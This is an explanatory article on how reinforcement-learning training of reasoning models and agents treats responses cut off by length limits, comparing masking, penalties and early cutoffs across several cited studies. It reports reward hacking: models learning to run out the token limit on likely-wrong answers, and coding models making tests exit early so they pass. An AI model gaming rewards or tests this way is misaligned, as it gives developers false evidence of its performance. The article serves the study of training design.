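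The DAPO team tested their models on AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from an American mathematics competition for school students. Accuracy was 30% with punishment and 36% with masking. A change unrelated to length then raised it to 38%, and the gradual penalty raised it to 41%. The team added these changes one after another, so the gain from each may depend on the ones before it.

The gradual penalty applies to the last 4,096 tokens before a limit of 20,480. A response of up to 16,384 tokens incurs no penalty, and a longer one receives

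(16,384 − length) / 4,096

For an answer of 18,432 tokens, the length penalty is −2,048/4,096 = −0.5. Before the penalty, a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one −1, so the totals at this length are 0.5 and −1.5. A response that reaches the limit without an answer scores −2.

The penalty applies to each step, starting late in the episode. Another 410 tokens lower the score by about 0.1. Since a correct answer scores 2 more than a wrong one of the same length, writing those tokens raises the expected score if they increase the chance of being correct by more than 5 percentage points. The model also has an incentive to stop working on a hopeless problem, because a wrong answer at 16,000 tokens scores −1 and an unfinished one scores −2.

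### How masking can reward running out of time

He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, trained models that already wrote long chains of reasoning. The first stage had a limit of about 8,000 tokens, or 8K, which cut off around 40% of responses at the start. With unfinished answers scoring 0, the average score on a question is

chance of finishing × accuracy of finished answers

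A model can therefore improve its score by finishing more often, even if its answers get worse. If it goes from finishing 60% of its answers with 70% accuracy to finishing 90% with 60% accuracy, its score rises from 42% to 54%. Something like this happened in the first 100 training steps: the overall score rose while the accuracy of finished answers fell sharply. Part of that fall may have come from finishing more of the hard problems, which tend to need longer responses, rather than from worse answers.

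He and colleagues hoped that masking would make the model improve its accuracy instead, and they tried two versions. Both set the advantage of an unfinished answer to 0, but only one of them still counted unfinished answers in the group mean. Suppose a model gives eight responses to a question, of which four are correct, two are wrong and two are unfinished. With rewards of 1 and 0, the advantages are:

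| Treatment of unfinished answers | Correct | Wrong | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punished | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Masked, but counted in the group mean | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Masked and left out of the group mean | +0.71 | −1.41 | 0 |

With the version in the last row, finished answers became more accurate, but the overall score fell and the share of unfinished answers kept growing. He and colleagues call this "a form of reward hacking".

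The advantages may explain why this happened. In the last row, finishing an attempt has a positive expected advantage only if its chance of being correct is above 67%, the average for finished answers. If the chance seems lower, the model does better by writing until the limit, where the advantage is 0. As it leaves more weak attempts unfinished, the average for finished answers rises, which raises the threshold. When the group mean includes unfinished answers, the threshold in this example is 50%, and it falls as more answers go unfinished. That limits the problem, and the results for this version did fall between those of the other two.

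All three treatments reached the same accuracy on AIME 2024 when the test allowed 32K tokens. Punishment shortened answers, but the model could still learn to use more tokens when a later stage raised the limit. For these reasons, He and colleagues dropped masking.

### What unfinished answers contain

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*, came to a different conclusion about short limits. They trained a model with 7 billion parameters in stages, and at first about 30% of its responses exceeded 8K tokens. Masking clearly helped at 8K, helped less at 16K and made almost no difference at 24K. At 32K it hurt:

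| Test after training at 32K | Masked | Punished |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 70.2% | 71.4% |
| AIME 2025 | 62.3% | 63.5% |
| LiveCodeBench v5 (programming) | 52.0% | 53.5% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 45.1% | 48.0% |

The gap on AIME 2024 could be chance, because sampling alone gives each score there a standard deviation of about 0.7 points. But the results agree on all four tests, which makes a small disadvantage more likely.

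Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, also found that masking helped substantially at 8K and much less at 20K. Many of the unfinished answers at 20K were repetitive or showed no sign of ending, while more of those at 8K were extended reasoning cut off by the length limit.

If the length limit cuts off an answer that was heading towards a correct solution, continuing had value, and punishing the answer discourages good reasoning. If the model was stuck in a loop, more tokens wouldn't have helped, so it is right to treat continuing as worthless. The choice between punishing unfinished answers and masking them (leaving them out of the training loss) therefore depends on how many would have turned out correct. If half would have, punishing them all gives the wrong signal half of the time. If only one in twenty would have, masking discards nineteen useful signals to avoid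 one misleading one.

Other experiments support the idea that very long answers are rarely close to success. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) raised its test limit from 32K to 64K tokens and found that the share of unfinished answers stayed about the same. *Re²* (2026) took incorrect responses, kept only the beginning of each and had models continue from there. For most of these responses, continuing from just the first 20% gave substantially lower accuracy than starting afresh. But some long answers do succeed with a higher limit. Raising the test limit from 32K to 64K increased the AIME 2024 scores of Liu, Yang and colleagues by about 2 points.

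The contents of unfinished answers don't fully explain why the Skywork and AceReason results differ at 8K. The AceReason team used relatively simple questions at that stage, so more of their unfinished answers may have been close to a solution. The two teams also started from different models, and neither tested which difference mattered.

If the right treatment of an unfinished response depends on its contents, a designer can inspect each one before deciding whether to mask it. *Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026) does this for coding models. It masks a response that reaches the limit only if it isn't repeating itself and its answer isn't already incorrect. This led to better final performance than masking all such responses or none. With every unfinished response masked, performance rose quickly and then declined. More masking also made responses grow faster towards the limit, as one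 would expect if running out of space isn't penalized.

Masking may also affect whether a model learns to stop at all. When Liu, Liu and colleagues trained instruction-following models without masking, a growing share of the overlong answers repeated endlessly. With masking, that share fell and stayed low. They conclude that masking helps the model distinguish a finished answer from an interrupted one. However, the share can also fall because more sound answers run over the limit. Masking did lead to longer responses at 20K, so the lower share doesn't establish their conclusion.

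### Limits that shorten answers on purpose

A developer who wants shorter answers can set a low limit and punish everything that exceeds it. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping*, tried this on a small reasoning model whose responses averaged about 10,000 tokens:

| Limit during training | Average length in tokens | Average accuracy on four tests | Accuracy on AIME 2024 |
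|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 10,177 | 56.9% | 28.9% |
| 8,192 tokens | 2,915 | 55.3% | 24.8% |
| 6,144 tokens | 2,009 | 52.3% | 20.2% |
| 4,096 tokens | 1,646 | 49.4% | 19.2% |

The 8,192-token limit shortened responses by 71% and lowered average accuracy by only 1.6 points, but accuracy on AIME fell by 4.1 points. More than 75% of responses to AIME problems exceeded 8,192 tokens, compared with 15% on MATH500, an easier test, so a uniform limit mostly penalizes responses to hard problems.

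The Laser method sets the length limit high enough that it rarely cuts a response off, and adds a bonus of 0.5 to correct answers below a target length. A correct answer that exceeds the target still earns 1, whereas a low limit would treat it as wrong. Later versions adjust the target during training and allow more tokens for harder questions. These versions raised AIME accuracy by 6.1 points over the original model while using 63% fewer tokens.

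Bonuses for short answers can create new problems. Liu, Zhou and colleagues also tested a method that gives correct answers a higher reward if they are shorter than others in the same group. The model learned to write answers that were too short, and at first its total reward rose while its accuracy fell.

A low limit can still work well if the rest of the algorithm suits it. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) uses a reward of 1 for a correct answer within the limit and 0 otherwise. It cites evidence that this simple rule can match the best available trade-offs between accuracy and length when paired with a suitable training objective.

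A short limit early in training can also make later stages more effective. In the AceReason experiments, training with an 8K limit first lowered accuracy on AIME 2025 from 48.4% to 44.6%. Accuracy then rose to 56.7% when training continued at 16K, while a model that skipped the first stage levelled off at 51.8%. Liu, Yang and colleagues suggest that the short limit taught the model to reason more concisely, which left it more room for hard problems later.

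He et al. found a similar benefit in training time. Starting with a length limit of 8K tokens and raising it to 16K gave the same accuracy as training at 16K throughout, but took about 100 fewer hours over 1,000 steps.

Low token limits favour short answers, so they can distort comparisons between training methods. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) reduced the training limit from 20,480 to 4,096 tokens and compared GRPO with a self-distillation method that produces shorter reasoning. Self-distillation had better early training scores, probably because more of its answers finished, but GRPO did better on two competition tests.

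Researchers can check for this distortion by repeating an experiment with a higher limit. *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) taught a model to use a particular marker word in its reasoning, and reinforcement learning then removed the word. About half of the responses reached the limit of 3,072 tokens, so pressure to be brief might have caused the removal. With a limit of 8,192 tokens, the word still almost disappeared from finished responses, which suggests that training acted against the word itself.

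### Why wrong answers can grow longer

A model's responses can grow longer during training without becoming more accurate. Fatemi and colleagues trace this partly to the way PPO averages its updates. PPO usually runs with γ = 1 and λ = 0.95, where λ controls how far back a surprise at the end of an episode affects earlier actions. If the value estimates are nearly constant along the response, the last token has an advantage of about R, the final reward minus the estimated value. The token before it has about 0.95R, the one before that 0.95²R, and so on.

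In a long response, these advantages add up to about R/(1 − λ), or 20R, however many tokens there are. PPO then averages over the T tokens of the response, which gives a loss of roughly

−R / (T(1 − λ))

For a value estimate of 0, the loss is:

| Final reward | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 (wrong) | +0.099 | +0.010 |
| +1 (correct) | −0.199 | −0.020 |

Fatemi and colleagues conclude that because PPO reduces its loss, it favours longer responses when the reward is negative and shorter ones when it is positive. The table is easier to interpret as the strength of the update for each response, since an update can't set the length directly. PPO discourages a wrong answer of 100 tokens about ten times as strongly as one of 1,000 tokens, so over many updates short wrong answers become rarer relative to long ones. It also reinforces short correct answers more strongly than long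 ones, so they become more common relative to long correct answers.

The effect of λ comes only from how the algorithm learns, whereas discounting gives an agent a real reason to delay a final penalty. At γ = 1, a wrong answer has a return of −0.5 whatever its length, so the model gains nothing by delaying it. In this calculation the effect of λ disappears at λ = 1, although Fatemi and colleagues warn that errors in the value estimates then matter much more.

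The effect also depends on averaging within each response. *DAPO* instead averages over all the tokens in a batch, so a response's total influence doesn't shrink as it gets longer. *DAPO* made this change because GRPO's averaging had penalized long, repetitive text too weakly, and response length had grown unhealthily.

Fatemi and colleagues tested their account by training a model with PPO on four olympiad problems that it never solved, so every response earned −0.5. Responses grew longer as the loss fell. They then trained the original model on eight problems that it could sometimes solve. Its average response length on four tests fell from 6,848 to 3,119 tokens, while average accuracy rose from 57.0% to 58.4%. That rise came entirely from a science test; accuracy on the three mathematics tests fell by 1 to 3 points. The results fit the theory, but the training sets were very small.

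GRPO can have a similar effect through the stop token. If a finished response has a negative advantage, the update makes the model less likely to stop at that point. But if every response to a question is wrong, all the advantages are 0. When Fatemi and colleagues trained with GRPO on the four unsolvable problems, only the penalty for departing from the original model still affected the updates, and responses shrank to fewer than 80 tokens, whereas PPO had made responses to the same problems longer.

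Answers can also get longer on problems that put no direct pressure on length. *Anti-Length Shift* (2026) observed this on easy questions that the model always answered correctly, where GRPO's advantages are 0. Training on hard questions had made the model more likely to use words such as "wait" and "however" everywhere. These words often start another round of reasoning, even when the answer is already clear.

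Training can therefore produce models that stop too early or run too long. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) reports both problems in a model trained to reason about sound. With plain GRPO, responses shrank almost to nothing because the model learned to answer without reasoning. With the paper's own reward but no length penalty, responses grew without limit. Restoring the penalty kept their length stable.

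### Agents that work over many turns

When a language model works as an agent, an episode can include many tool calls or questions. The agent may end it by submitting its work, but the developer can also limit turns, tokens or time. If a run ends unfinished, the developer again has to choose between penalizing and masking it. Masking avoids a misleading penalty when the run failed because an external server stopped responding. A penalty is more appropriate if the agent spent 30 turns repeating the same search. If every unfinished run were masked, the agent could avoid penalties by stalling on tasks it is likely to fail.

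Agents that write code can also control when other programs end. Coding models have made test programs exit early so that the tests counted as passed.

Developers can cut off an agent's run before it reaches any fixed limit. Zou, Chen and colleagues (2025) do this in *Reducing Belief Deviation in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM Agents* for agents that must ask questions to solve a puzzle. These agents often lose track of what they have learned and then ask useless questions until the run ends. In training, the failure can count against the good questions they asked earlier.

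Suppose the agent's estimated chance of success is 30%, and a good question raises it to 60%. The agent then gets confused and fails. With γ = λ = 1, the advantage of the good question is the final reward minus the estimate before the question, 0 − 0.3 = −0.3, so training discourages it. If the developer cuts the run off when progress stops and bootstraps from the estimate at that point, the advantage is 0.6 − 0.3 = +0.3.

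The T³ method uses a different sign of stalled progress for each task. When the agent has to guess a hidden number, T³ cuts the training episode short as soon as a guess contradicts earlier feedback. In a puzzle with yes-or-no questions, it does so after five consecutive replies of "unknown". When the agent has to identify hidden circuits from a list of candidates, T³ does so after three turns that eliminate no candidates.

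Zou and colleagues combined T³ with three training algorithms. Accuracy on the circuit task rose from 61.7% to 77.8% with PPO, and accuracy on the number task rose from 61.3% to 91.4% with GRPO. Across all tasks, the method used up to 34% fewer tokens. GRPO has no value estimates, so the calculation above can't explain its improvement. It may have benefited because the updates included fewer useless turns.

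Cutting runs in the wrong place can be very costly. Zou and colleagues tested this on the circuit task by varying T³'s rule and by cutting runs at random:

| When training cut the run | Accuracy on the circuit task |
|---|---|
| No early cut | 61.7% |
| After 2 turns without progress | 69.2% |
| After 3 turns without progress | 77.8% |
| After 4 turns without progress | 79.3% |
| At random, 10% chance per turn | 69.0% |
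| At random, 20% chance per turn | 57.5% |
| At random, 50% chance per turn | 13.2% |

With a 50% chance of a cut on every turn, only about 6% of runs get past the fourth turn, so the agent rarely has time to gather the information it needs. With a 10% chance, about 66% of runs get that far. Random cuts at the 10% rate still improved accuracy, so part of the benefit comes just from shortening runs. Cutting a run only after several turns without progress worked much better, because it preserved most of the useful exploration.

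The best proportion of runs to cut short varies between tasks. On the circuit task, where the agent can eliminate candidates from a fixed list, the best rules cut relatively few runs. In the open-ended yes-or-no puzzle, one of the best rules ended a run when a question closely resembled an earlier one, and it soon cut nearly every run. Some rules also require information that a developer may not have. In the task where the agent had to infer a user's taste in films, for example, the main rule compared the agent's guesses with the user's true preferences.
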